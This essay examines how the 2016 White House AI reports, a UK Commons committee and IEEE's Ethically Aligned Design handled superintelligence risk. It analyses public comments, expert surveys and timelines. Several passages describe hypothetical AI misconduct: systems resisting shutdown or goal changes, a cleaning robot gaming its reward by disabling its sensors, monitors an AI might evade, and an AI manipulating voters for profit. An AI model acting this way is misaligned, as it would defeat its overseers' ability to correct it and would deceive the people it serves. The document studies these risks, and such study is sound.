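# How 2016–2017 government and standards documents treated long-term superintelligence risk

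## The superintelligence argument and the documents that had to answer it

In 2016 and 2017, the Obama White House, a UK House of Commons committee and the international engineering association IEEE each published documents on artificial intelligence (AI). The documents dealt mostly with immediate issues, such as jobs, biased decisions, self-driving cars and research budgets. But scientists and technology executives had worried publicly since 2014 that machines might one day far exceed human ability and escape human control, and the three organizations also had to decide how to address that concern.

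The AI systems in use in 2016 were narrow AI, built for particular tasks such as translating text or playing the board game Go. General AI, or AGI, is a hypothetical system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. A superintelligence would far exceed human ability in nearly every cognitive field.

### The argument

The argument starts from the possibility that machines will eventually exceed human ability. In a 2014 opinion article in The Independent, headlined *Stephen Hawking*, the physicist and three other scientists wrote that no law of physics prevents particles from forming arrangements that compute better than a human brain does. Irving Good had conjectured in 1965 that machines with superhuman intelligence could keep improving their own design, an idea now known as the intelligence explosion. The rest of the argument does not depend on this conjecture,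 because people would face the same machines even if progress were slow, though they would have more time to prepare.

In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) argued that a non-negligible chance of superintelligence is enough to justify modest spending on research, just as a small chance of fire justifies insuring a house. They recalled that Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived the chain reaction. The anecdote shows that eminent people can misjudge what is possible, but it gives no probability for superintelligence, and the insurance comparison does not settle how much to spend. In 2008–09 an expert panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a learned society, was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion,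 though its members still recommended research to define the idea better.

The next claim is that a capable system pursues the goal it has, which may not be the goal its designers intended. "Pursues" means that the system selects whatever actions score best on a measure its designers wrote down, and need not imply desire. Russell and colleagues took their example from a textbook, in which designers instruct a robot vacuum cleaner that can empty its own container to clean up as much dirt as possible. The robot scores best by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again, because its designers wanted a clean floor but measured the dirt collected.

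A formal proof of correctness would not catch the mistake, because it shows only that "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". The error is in ψ, which the vacuum cleaner may satisfy perfectly. No one can prove that ψ captures what people want, because there is no separate formal definition of "desirable" to check it against. The owner of a vacuum cleaner notices the problem and someone rewrites the requirement, but designers of a system that acts across many domains would have to get far more right. Russell and colleagues used law as an example, arguing that nobody could turn a whole body of law into a measure for a machine to maximise, and that a literal version would work badly anyway because legislators rely on human readers who already share the background values. Making a system pursue what its designers or users actually want is called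 goal alignment, or value alignment.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) rejected the natural objection that a truly intelligent machine would see that its goal was foolish. He took intelligence to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, and argued that more or less any level of it could be combined with more or less any final goal, including maximising the number of paperclips. He called this the orthogonality thesis. It could hold even if objective moral truths exist, because a machine might plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them fully. But the thesis concerns only what is logically possible. How often designers would end up with a bad goal depends on how hard good goals are to specify, which has to be judged from cases like the vacuum cleaner.

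If the goal is wrong, people will want to correct it, and the system may resist. Bostrom observed that an agent whose goal concerns the future is usually more likely to achieve it if the agent still exists and still has that goal. Staying in operation and keeping its goal unchanged therefore help an agent achieve almost any goal, whether or not anyone programmed it to want to survive. This is an instance of his instrumental convergence thesis. Russell and colleagues concluded that a system that selects the actions that best complete its task would rationally avoid shutdown, repurposing or alteration. They called systems without this tendency corrigible, an existing term, and thought research on building them looked tractable.

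Bostrom listed exceptions. For instance, an agent might rewrite its goals to make its promises credible. Later critics have raised stronger objections. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, pointed out that the reasoning depends on an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, examined four challenges to it, including moral realism and the untidy case of human motivation. These disputes affect how generally the tendency would hold, but there is still reason to check for it in any particular powerful machine.

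The argument's conclusion is that designers need to give such a system the right goal before they switch it on. Programmers ordinarily repair faults after release, but this system may resist repair and be too capable for people to overrule. The physicist Max Tegmark told Scientific American that people made mistakes with fire and then invented the fire extinguisher, whereas with human-level AI "we want to get things right the first time".

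The argument is weakest on timing. If superintelligent machines are decades away, a government may reasonably ask whether research done now would apply to them. Hawking and his co-authors answered that if an alien civilisation sent word that it would arrive in a few decades, people would not simply wait. This analogy assumes that useful preparation is possible, which is the point in dispute for machines of unknown design.

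### How it reached the public

Bostrom made the argument at book length in *Superintelligence* (Oxford University Press, 2014). By October 2016, the magazine *Wired* was asking Obama about it, according to *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the goal problem.

Hawking's article had appeared in The Independent on 1 May 2014. He wrote it with Tegmark, the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook. They warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be humanity's worst mistake, and complained that little serious research on the subject was being done outside a few non-profit institutes. Three of the four sat on the advisory board of one such institute, Cambridge's Centre for the Study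 of Existential Risk (University of Cambridge, 2014).

On 24 October 2014 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably humanity's "biggest existential threat". Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) reports that he was increasingly inclined to favour regulatory oversight, perhaps at national and international level. The Washington Examiner's *Space entrepreneur thinks artificial intelligence is ‘summoning the demon’* (2014) took its headline from another of his remarks at the event. Musk shared the scientists' alarm, but he raised the prospect of regulation, while they asked for research.

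The request for research became an organised effort in January 2015. The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark had co-founded the year before, held a conference in Puerto Rico on 2–4 January and announced an open letter on 11 January. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Cambridge centre, lists early signatories including the president of AAAI, a research director at Microsoft, Peter Norvig of Google, all three founders of the AI company DeepMind, Bostrom, Hawking and Musk. The letter itself, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), eventually collected 11,251 signatures. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, reported that on 15 January Musk announced a $10 million gift for the kind of research the signatories wanted.

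These names show that people within the field were also concerned, but they are poor evidence that the signatories feared superintelligence. The letter they signed described AI's potential benefits as huge and proposed research on how to reap them while avoiding pitfalls, which someone sceptical about superintelligence could easily endorse. The accompanying agenda by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark opened with labour markets, law and the reliability of near-term systems, and discussed the intelligence explosion only at the end. The campaign also had a small core. Tegmark co-wrote the article and the agenda and co-founded the institute behind the letter, while Hawking and Musk both advised the Cambridge centre.

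### Concrete Problems in AI Safety

In June 2016 six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley restated part of the concern for machine learning, the family of methods in which a system derives its rules from data. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents, by which they meant unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. They thought that extreme scenarios about superintelligent agents could make the discussion needlessly speculative, and chose five problems that researchers could begin testing at once. A fictional office-cleaning robot served to illustrate them:

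- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quicker route, and its designers scored only the cleaning.
- Reward hacking: designers reward the robot when it detects no mess, and it disables its own vision or covers the mess up.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but its designers cannot afford to have people check every item.
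- Safe exploration: the robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but never by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- Distributional shift: strategies that worked in the office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

Side effects and reward hacking arise, as in the vacuum cleaner example, because the designers wrote down the wrong objective. Scalable oversight is a problem when the designers can recognise a good result but lack the resources to judge results often enough. Unsafe exploration and distributional shift can occur even when the objective is correct, because the system has learned from too little experience or the wrong kind.

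The paper discusses two simple ways to limit a robot's side effects, and both have problems. The first penalises the robot according to the distance d(sᵢ, s₀) between the present state of its surroundings, sᵢ, and their initial state, s₀. A robot that minimises this distance will resist all change, including changes that people make. The second compares the surroundings with how they would have looked had the robot done nothing. But "nothing" is hard to define, because a robot that suddenly stops acting while it carries a heavy box may do a lot of damage.

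These examples let an official take up the goal problem without holding any view about superintelligence, but they also narrowed the problem. Amodei and colleagues mentioned resistance to shutdown as an interesting question in its own right but did not include it among their five problems. They expected the five to matter more as systems grew more capable, and admitted that the risk of larger accidents was harder to gauge. No experiment in 2016 could settle whether a remedy that works on a cleaning robot would still work on a system smarter than its overseers.

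### The documents and their standing

The White House released two documents on 12 October 2016 through the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), which coordinates science policy across federal agencies. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* was a general policy report, and the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* set priorities for federally funded research. An interagency subcommittee developed the policy report after the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) held five public workshops and issued a call for comments that drew 161 responses. OSTP's director, John Holdren, and the US chief technology officer, Megan Smith, signed the report's covering letter. A further report, on automation and the economy, followed that December.

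None of the three documents made law, but they could recommend action to federal agencies and others on behalf of an administration that had little more than three months left when the first two appeared. The NSTC's technology committee concluded in the policy report that the long-term concern about superintelligence should have little impact on current policy.

*Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) is a report by the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, a cross-party select committee of MPs that takes evidence and makes recommendations. The government must respond to the committee's reports but need not accept them. The MPs took up the subject after ministers could not supply a short statement of the evidence behind their AI policy. They opened the inquiry in March 2016, received 67 written submissions and heard 12 witnesses. The House ordered the report printed on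 13 September and published it on 12 October.

The NSTC reports and Obama's interview in Wired came out the same day, so none of these is a reply to the others. The MPs mentioned that the White House had held workshops and launched a review, but the House had ordered their report to be printed a month before the NSTC released its conclusions. Where the British and American reports agree, the more likely explanation is that both drew on the same public debate.

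IEEE published *Ethically Aligned Design* as a draft on 13 December 2016, with comments due by 6 March 2017, and a second draft followed in December 2017. More than a hundred contributors worked in committees, one of which was devoted entirely to general AI and superintelligence. IEEE, which has over 400,000 members, writes technical standards, but these drafts contained only candidate recommendations that organisations were free to adopt or ignore. IEEE expected to submit some of the material to its formal standards process, and had already approved three standards projects linked to the initiative.

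### Adopt, defer, dismiss or leave out

An institution can respond to the goal problem in four ways. It adopts the concern if it accepts it and attaches an action. It defers the concern if it accepts the possibility but assigns little or no present action. It dismisses the concern if it rejects it as unworthy of attention. It omits the concern if it takes no position, which includes quoting someone else's warning without comment.

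Because none of these documents could compel anybody, "action" has to mean a definite proposal: a research priority, a sum of money, or a task for a named body. A modest research programme qualifies, but a sentence supporting long-term thinking does not if nobody has to do anything differently as a result.

Officials may also respond differently to different parts of the argument. For example, they could defer planning for an intelligence explosion because it seems too remote, but still fund research on badly specified goals. Their reasons matter too. Waiting because general AI is decades off is a mistake if progress comes sooner, while relying on existing policies can be a mistake whenever general AI arrives, if the risk requires something those policies lack.

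## What experts and interest groups told the White House in 2016

The NSTC chartered its AI subcommittee in May 2016. That year, OSTP's workshops and call for comments let people who had argued about superintelligence in the press make their case to officials. They disagreed sharply about whether superintelligence was a serious prospect, but less about what the government should do. Leading advocates of early work on the risk did not want new regulation, and several sceptics wanted research on AI safety.

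### The workshop on safety and control

The workshop most relevant to superintelligence risk took place at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh on 28 June 2016. Spice (2016) announced 17 technical experts in a university press release, *Workshop Explores How Artificial Intelligence Can Be Engineered for Safety and Control*, and described the event as the third of four that OSTP was co-hosting. The number later grew to five. The organiser, William Scherlis, wanted engineers to build safety into AI systems while design practices were still forming. One example was a self-driving car that has to hand control to a human driver while passing through roadworks on a rainy night.

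Carnegie Mellon University's event page, *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2016), explained the interest in safety by saying that many technical leaders believed doubts about the safety of smart systems had become the main limit on using them. The page did not mention superintelligence.

The university also held a technical workshop the day before, with different speakers. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* (2016), Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute and Dario Amodei, first author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, spoke at the workshop. Neither spoke at the public event that OSTP co-sponsored, nor did anyone from MIRI or Bostrom's institute. The speakers at the public event came from universities, companies such as Google and Uber, and government bodies including the National Security Council and the research agencies DARPA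 and IARPA. They included Tom Dietterich, the president of AAAI.

Long-term risk came up on the technical day, according to one audience member's notes. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft said that scientists should engage with both the public and the experts who worried about superintelligence, but did not say whether he shared the worry. Mallah argued that even a slight mismatch between a machine's values and people's could have very bad results. Amodei regarded superintelligence as an extreme case of the accidents he already studied, and thought it was too early to work on it directly. According to the same notes, most talks over the two days dealt with the reliability of systems already in use or close to it, which fits the near-term purpose the organisers had announced.

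### The request for information

OSTP published its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) on 27 June in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. It set a deadline of 22 July and a limit of 2,000 words for responses. The safety and control of AI was one of its 11 topics, which also included gaps in research, law, jobs, training and data sets. Felten and Lyons (2016), two OSTP officials, released the 161 responses on 6 September.

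OSTP's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) collects answers from companies, learned societies and individuals, including someone who signed as "Concerned Truck Driver" and someone who asked whether officials had seen *Terminator*. Some respondents replied more than once, so there were fewer than 161 of them. X, the research company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, for example, sent nearly the same text twice. Because the respondents selected themselves, the number on each side is weak evidence of expert opinion, and the answers are more useful for the reasons they give.

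### The case for starting early

Nick Bostrom replied for the Future of Humanity Institute, his research centre at Oxford, and for a related centre at Oxford and Cambridge. He cited a survey he had co-written, in which most of the AI experts who answered expected machines to at least match a typical person in most professions before 2050. He wrote that without research on safety and control, it might become difficult to ensure that such systems behaved as their designers intended, and that accidents with sufficiently advanced ones could seriously endanger society. But he thought regulation on these grounds would be "extremely premature and undesirable", because existing systems were far too weak to pose such a threat and might remain so for decades.

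He asked the government to fund technical research instead, and named four topics that he called "shovel ready". Two of them, scalable oversight and reward hacking, were also among the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The third was interruptibility, which means removing a system's incentive to resist when people try to halt it. His institute had recently worked on this with DeepMind. The fourth was value learning, or how a system can infer what people want without asking them directly, even though people do not always act rationally. He expected progress on value learning to ease some of the other problems.

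The list gave officials specific topics to fund, and he cited published work on each. But he asserted but did not show that the results would carry over to much more powerful machines. For instance, he wrote that solving interruptibility would ensure that people could halt "even high capability AI systems" in an emergency. He was also an interested party, since he named his own institute among the groups the NSTC's subcommittee should consult.

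Bostrom listed AI researchers who shared the concern, including two founders of DeepMind, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, to show that it was not confined to outsiders. Yet DeepMind's response did not mention superintelligence. Sean Legassick, who submitted it, described AI as a tool that people would design, control and direct, and wrote about data security, biased decisions and a treaty to ban autonomous weapons. The omission does not show that the founders disagreed with Bostrom, because a company may have other reasons to avoid the subject in a letter to a government.

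Mallah, writing for the Future of Life Institute, recommended that at least 5% of AI funding go to safety, robustness, value alignment and interpretability (making a system's workings understandable to people). He did not explain how he arrived at the figure. One member of the public had told OSTP to "Use Clarke's three laws!", presumably meaning Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Mallah argued that adding a fourth or fifth law to Asimov's three would only postpone the problem, because the system would find the next easiest way to satisfy the rules as written.

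Ian Goodfellow wrote the response for OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, together with colleagues and a Bloomberg reporter, Jack Clark. He wrote that it would be important "over the very long term" to build systems that understand their users' values and act on them. He said public funding could help researchers start before serious problems occurred. He spent only one paragraph on this and much more space on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too subtly for a person to notice but enough to make a machine misread them, such as by taking a stop sign for a yield sign. He also expected AI to make most people permanently unemployable, and wanted the government to plan for that as it plans for natural disasters.

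Andrew Critch of MIRI was concerned that machine-learning researchers weren't trained enough to try to break their own systems, as people in computer security routinely do to find weaknesses. He thought this was because machine learning had recently advanced by building things and seeing what happened. He considered that method useful for current systems but unacceptable for a superintelligent machine, which might find clever ways around its constraints. He therefore wanted a theory that would let researchers reason about such a machine before they ran it, even in a test.

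No such theory existed in 2016. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, proposed working towards one by combining machine learning, program verification and the mathematical study of formal agents. In the excerpts MIRI published, he recommended against broad regulation, because experts were very uncertain about the future of AI and the research could do a great deal of good in the near term.

Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher and co-founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, wanted governments to help academics, companies and policymakers coordinate. He thought machines might surpass human intelligence within the lifetimes of "our children and grandchildren". His text is headed as written evidence to a committee, so he probably reused a submission to the House of Commons inquiry.

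Price recalled that Irving Good once tried to estimate the economic value of an ultra-intelligent machine. Good started from an estimate that economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth £100 billion to the economy, and suggested the machine might be worth a million times as much. But he added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning the effect might be harmful.

### The case against treating it as a policy problem

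Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, wrote that fears of rogue AI rest on the assumption that machines can become sentient and acquire a will of their own. He considered this a misunderstanding of the technology, which he said operates only within the limits people set. But the advocates had not made that assumption. Soares wrote that researchers were worried about systems that pursue their programmed goals "all too well" when those goals differ from what the designers intended.

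Day worried that misconceptions about AI would lead to reckless regulation. He thought existing laws and regulators dealt well with privacy, security, safety and ethics. But he listed basic research into safety and bias among the things the government could support.

Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, had a better objection. He thought officials should not talk as if the danger of a runaway AI were known, because nobody had quantified it. This objection holds even if the advocates have described the goal problem correctly. Bostrom's survey estimated when machines might match people at most jobs, not how likely those machines were to escape control. But a risk that nobody can quantify may still justify some research, and Hagemann himself approvingly quoted a Future of Life Institute statement in favour of supporting AI safety research.

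He also argued that private organisations such as OpenAI were already ahead in thinking about general AI. Goodfellow's request for public funding in OpenAI's own response weakens this as a reason for government to stay out.

Sven Koenig replied on behalf of the leadership of the special interest group on AI at the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a learned society for computing. He wrote that most experts thought superintelligence was decades away and might never arrive, and that media attention to science fiction and to celebrities without expertise had made part of the public afraid of it. Koenig worried about exaggerated hopes as well as exaggerated fears. People who overestimate AI may use it where it is unsafe, and their disappointment can produce a backlash against research. That is a good reason for officials to describe current systems accurately, but it has no bearing on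 what later systems might do. His list of research needs included ways to guarantee that AI systems are safe, and systems that reflect human values.

Daniel Castro and Joshua New of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, submitted the most dismissive of these responses. They wanted OSTP to help dispel "alarmist myths", including the idea that AI would wipe out humanity. They explained at some length why they did not expect mass unemployment, but gave no comparable argument about extinction.

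### AAAI's mixed answer

AAAI described itself as the largest AI society in the world, with more than 3,000 members. Its government relations committee prepared the response in coordination with Dietterich, the society's president. The committee wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence as Bostrom's book presented it, and that prominent people from other disciplines had reinforced the idea in the media. It thought narrow successes, such as DeepMind's AlphaGo program winning at Go, had misled people into believing that AI systems had general, human-level intelligence. It argued that "false perceptions of threat" should not be a reason to curtail AI research.

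The committee cited no survey to support the word "most". Bostrom cited one, but its results do not contradict the committee's claim, since a researcher could expect machines to do most jobs by 2050 and still doubt that they would become superintelligent or uncontrollable.

In the same response, AAAI asked for much of what the advocates wanted. It said that research on safer and more robust methods was urgent, and that the field had not always paid attention to the risks of high-stakes decisions. It called for a new discipline of "AI Safety Engineering", with research funding. It also wanted ways to keep systems that continue learning after release within safety limits, and warned that existing formal verification techniques would not be enough.

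AAAI also wrote that systems making critical decisions must follow "values aligned with prospective human users and society", but admitted that nobody yet knew how to build ethical principles into a machine. As a first step, it suggested collecting examples of decisions, with the ethical and unethical actions available in each.

AAAI accepted that designers need to give AI systems the right goals, but did not think superintelligence was the reason to work on this. That position is consistent if losing control of an AI system is, as the committee put it, "no different" from losing control of any other autonomous system, because engineers could then adapt safety practices from other fields. AAAI proposed, among other things, software that detects dangerous behaviour and shuts the system down. According to the superintelligence argument, a capable enough system would try to prevent this, whereas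 a faulty autopilot would not. AAAI did not address that difference, although it is central to whether ordinary safety engineering would be enough.

AAAI was also more open to new rules than Bostrom was. It wanted a working group to develop model laws on responsibility for AI decisions, and legislatures to act gradually, based on a system's autonomy and purpose. It suggested that the government consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings so that people could still oversee them.

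### Other proposals for control

Kentaro Toyama, a professor at the University of Michigan, asked for tighter regulation than any of the groups above. He imagined a social media company in 2032 whose AI system has the sole goal of maximising profit. The system calculates that profits are 0.6% higher when one party holds the presidency, so it changes what users see in five swing states to help that party win. The example requires a badly chosen goal and a lot of influence, but not superintelligence. Toyama proposed licences and government oversight for the riskiest systems, and for some of them a record of every decision, similar to an aircraft's black box.

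Manuel Beltran of Boeing took general AI seriously and thought it had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences". He suggested that an approach from aviation could later control more general AI. In 2010 a Fire Scout military drone had gone out of control over Washington, and Boeing was investigating a separate device that would monitor an aircraft's autonomous system and take over if it misbehaved. Beltran specified that the AI must not be able to get around the device, but did not explain how to guarantee this if the AI was more capable than the device's designers.

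*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which was about a month old when the consultation closed, appealed to people with very different politics. Bostrom and Mallah cited it, and X and Google endorsed its approach. William Rinehart of the American Action Forum, a think tank that favours light regulation, divided AI risks into three types that closely follow the paper's grouping. He concluded that accidents in medicine would differ so much from those in weather forecasting that no single regulatory framework could cover both, a claim that isn't in the paper.

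### Which requests reappeared in the reports

Several of these requests resemble passages in the White House documents, though the resemblance does not prove that the responses influenced the text. According to passages reprinted by MIRI, the NSTC's policy report supported "investing in research on longer-term capabilities and how their challenges might be managed". The report also discussed the problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and the accompanying research plan addressed value alignment by name. MIRI called the outcome very promising and the policy recommendations on general AI reasonable. Soares had asked for research and advised against broad regulation, so the absence of new rules was consistent with his advice.

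The NSTC also made a recommendation similar to AAAI's proposal for a discipline of safety engineering. It asked AI professionals, safety professionals and their societies to work towards a mature field of AI safety engineering, whereas AAAI had also asked for research funding.

The NSTC's view of the timing was similar to the sceptics'. It agreed with what it described as a consensus among private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away, and said that superintelligence should not be the main driver of AI policy. Castro and New had wanted it to call the concern a myth, but it did not, and it said that prudence required some attention to the possibility. At the workshops, officials had asked researchers how the government could tell that general AI was approaching, and the policy report sets out their answers as possible milestones.

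The policy report's discussion of superintelligence does not specify an amount or share of funding, so it has no equivalent of Mallah's 5%. Mallah and Soares had also urged the government to encourage cooperation between developers, so that a race would not tempt them to neglect safety. The NSTC did not take up that advice there either.

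## The White House argument that superintelligence should not change current policy

The NSTC dealt with superintelligence mainly in five paragraphs on pages 7 and 8 of *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, between an account of narrow AI and an introduction to machine learning. It argued that the government should do nearly the same things whether or not concern about superintelligence was justified.

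### The passage

The argument has four premises:

- General AI is at least decades away.
- An intelligence explosion is far from certain, and may not be possible.
- In the near to medium term, the right policies are "almost exactly the same" whether the fears are justified or not.
- The best way to prepare for speculative long-term risks is to work on the security, privacy and safety problems that already exist.

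The NSTC concluded that concerns about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy, apart from investment in research on longer-term capabilities and some attention to the possibility of harm.

The passage describes the danger as a "dystopian vision" in which machines become too advanced for people to understand or control, and humanity loses control of its future or dies out. The NSTC contrasted this with a "more positive view", held by many researchers, in which intelligent systems assist people and are designed to be safe and ethical. This contrast is misleading, because people who worried about superintelligence wanted the same outcome but doubted that designers knew how to achieve it.

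The two-page passage traces the fear of superintelligence to science fiction and to recent statements by "some influential industry leaders". It does not mention that AI researchers such as Stuart Russell shared the concern, or explain why they did. It also does not mention badly specified goals, although the report later discusses *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

### When general AI might arrive

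The NSTC gave several reasons for thinking general AI was far off. Researchers had tried for decades to reach it by extending narrow AI, with little success. Narrow AI was a collection of separate methods, and each application seemed to need its own, so there was no single solution to generalise. Past predictions had also been too optimistic. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon expected computers to beat people at chess within ten years, but it took forty. The NSTC warned that a machine's success at one task did not imply it would soon have much broader abilities.

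These were good reasons not to expect general AI in the next few years, but little evidence of how long the obstacles would last. John Holdren and Megan Smith nevertheless wrote in their covering letter that it was "very unlikely" that machines would match or exceed people's broad intelligence within 20 years (before October 2036).

The report's own evidence does not justify that much confidence. In a footnote, the NSTC said expert estimates ranged from 2030 to centuries away, but gave no source. Since 2030 was only 14 years off, some experts disagreed with what the NSTC called a consensus that general AI was at least decades away. The NSTC also cited a review that found technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than a coin flip, and another that covered 95 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012, most of which put general AI within the next 20 years.

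So many failed predictions are a reason to distrust both promises of general AI within 20 years and confident claims that it will take longer. Experts had also recently underestimated progress. The best error rate on a well-known image recognition test fell from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015, below the human rate of 5%, and the NSTC noted that the pace of improvement in those years surprised experts.

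The NSTC also cited the survey that Bostrom had mentioned to OSTP, Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. In 2012 and 2013 they asked four groups when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. They received 170 responses from 549 invitations, a rate of 31%. The median answers were:

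| Group | Responses | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Participants in two conferences on general AI | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
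| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The NSTC reported the 2040 figure and called such predictions highly uncertain, but it did not compare them with the covering letter. A straight line between the overall medians for 10% and 50% gives a chance of about 41% by 2036, and the same calculation for the most-cited authors gives about 28%. Neither figure fits the words "very unlikely", though both are only rough guides because the medians for separate questions need not describe any one person's view.

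There are good reasons to discount the survey. Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted the conferences that supplied 115 of the 170 responses, and people attracted to a conference on general AI probably expect it sooner than most researchers do. The overall median of 2040 is the same as the median for the general AI conference, while the medians for the other three groups were 2048 or 2050. Müller and Bostrom also excluded "never" answers from the averages. Seven people gave that answer to the 50% question and 28 to the 90% question. A machine that meets the survey's definition by doing most jobs as well as a typical person may still fall short of the NSTC's, which requires it to match people across the full range of cognitive tasks.

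The answers also depend on who is asked and how. Müller and Bostrom reprinted a poll from a 2006 Dartmouth College conference, where respondents were asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 answers, 41% were "more than 50 years" and 41% were "never".

Later surveys fit the NSTC's estimate better than the one it cited. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers that recontacted respondents to a 2016 survey. The 2016 respondents gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2058, and the later survey found little change overall, though in one comparison the date moved from 2062 to 2076. Forecasts for particular tasks were less stable. In 2016 respondents gave a 50% chance that an AI would write a New York Times bestseller by 2059, but in 2019 the date was 2034. Forecasts that can shift by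 25 years in such a short time are a weak basis for long-term policy. By 2026, half of the covering letter's 20 years had passed, and it was still too early to tell whether its prediction was right.

Even if the NSTC was right about the date, the government could not necessarily wait. Researchers had told officials that major advances in computer science took 15 years or more to move from the laboratory to mature industrial use. If safety methods took as long, a method needed in 2040 would have to exist in a laboratory by 2025, and one needed in 2030 would have had to exist by 2015. A long timescale is a better reason to delay detailed rules, which depend on how the machines work, than to delay research. The NSTC supported research, which is consistent with this.

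### Whether an intelligence explosion is likely

In another footnote, the NSTC expressed doubts about an intelligence explosion, saying that machine intelligence could plausibly keep increasing gradually "even after surpassing human intelligence". The goal problem does not depend on an explosion, so gradual growth would mainly give people more time to work on it.

Most respondents to the survey also doubted that the change would be sudden. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of the arrival of high-level machine intelligence, but a 75% chance that they would within 30 years. The most-cited authors gave chances of 5% and 50%.

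Ed Felten, a computer scientist, co-chaired the subcommittee that developed the report. In January 2018, he explained the same doubt in more detail in a series of posts on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. The posts do not show what he thought in 2016 or who wrote the footnote.

In CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, Felten described himself as a "Singularity skeptic". The singularity is a popular name for the intelligence explosion and the changes that would follow. He argued that for a literal singularity to occur, the doubling time of machine intelligence would have to keep shrinking until it reached zero. He knew of no theoretical reason to expect that, and said that almost nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially.

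The AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in a comment below the post. He pointed out that almost every measure of human output has grown faster than exponentially over the long run, and that population growth had risen from 0.001% to 1% a year. He agreed that growth would eventually hit limits, but he thought most people would call it a singularity if growth rates first rose far above today's, perhaps to 10% or 100% a year.

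Felten's next post on the CITP blog compared machine design to chess. Over more than 30 years, computers and chess algorithms had improved exponentially, but the programs' Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, had risen in nearly a straight line. Designing better machines might have similarly diminishing returns. If machine intelligence improves at a rate proportional to the intelligence already achieved, it grows exponentially. If the rate is proportional only to the logarithm of that intelligence, it grows over time T like T log(T), which is barely faster than a straight line. Felten thought this kind of result was very plausible, though he said nobody could know for sure. He concluded that people who predict an intelligence explosion have to explain why machine design would be different from chess.

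Felten reported in CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) that some readers replied that a steady rise in Elo ratings is an exponential improvement in quality. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should win 64% of the time, which is odds of about 1.8 to 1. Each further 100 points multiplies the odds by the same amount, so a 400-point advantage gives odds of 10 to 1. Whether progress looks linear or exponential therefore depends partly on the scale. Felten wrote in *Singularity Skepticism 4* that measuring intelligence to support claims about its growth is very complicated. This makes both predictions of an intelligence explosion and his own argument from chess harder to defend.

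In the same post, Felten considered tasks measured by error rate, such as face recognition. In his model, AI adds no value until it makes fewer mistakes than people do. Its value then rises quickly and levels off as errors approach zero, so a graph of that value over a long period looks like a single step. Felten admitted that the model was too simple, because improvement at one task might help with others. One commenter replied that a step from useless to nearly perfect, if it happened across many tasks, would be the kind of lasting change people meant by a singularity.

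Felten's argument is a reason to think a sudden intelligence explosion is less likely. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad later argued that the case for such an explosion, including Bostrom's version, relies on poorly supported growth assumptions. But chess also shows that slow progress can take machines well beyond human ability. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, and chess programs have kept improving since.

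### Whether the policies would be the same

The argument depends mostly on its claim about near-term policy. If that claim is true, the government can set current policy without knowing when general AI will arrive or how dangerous it will be.

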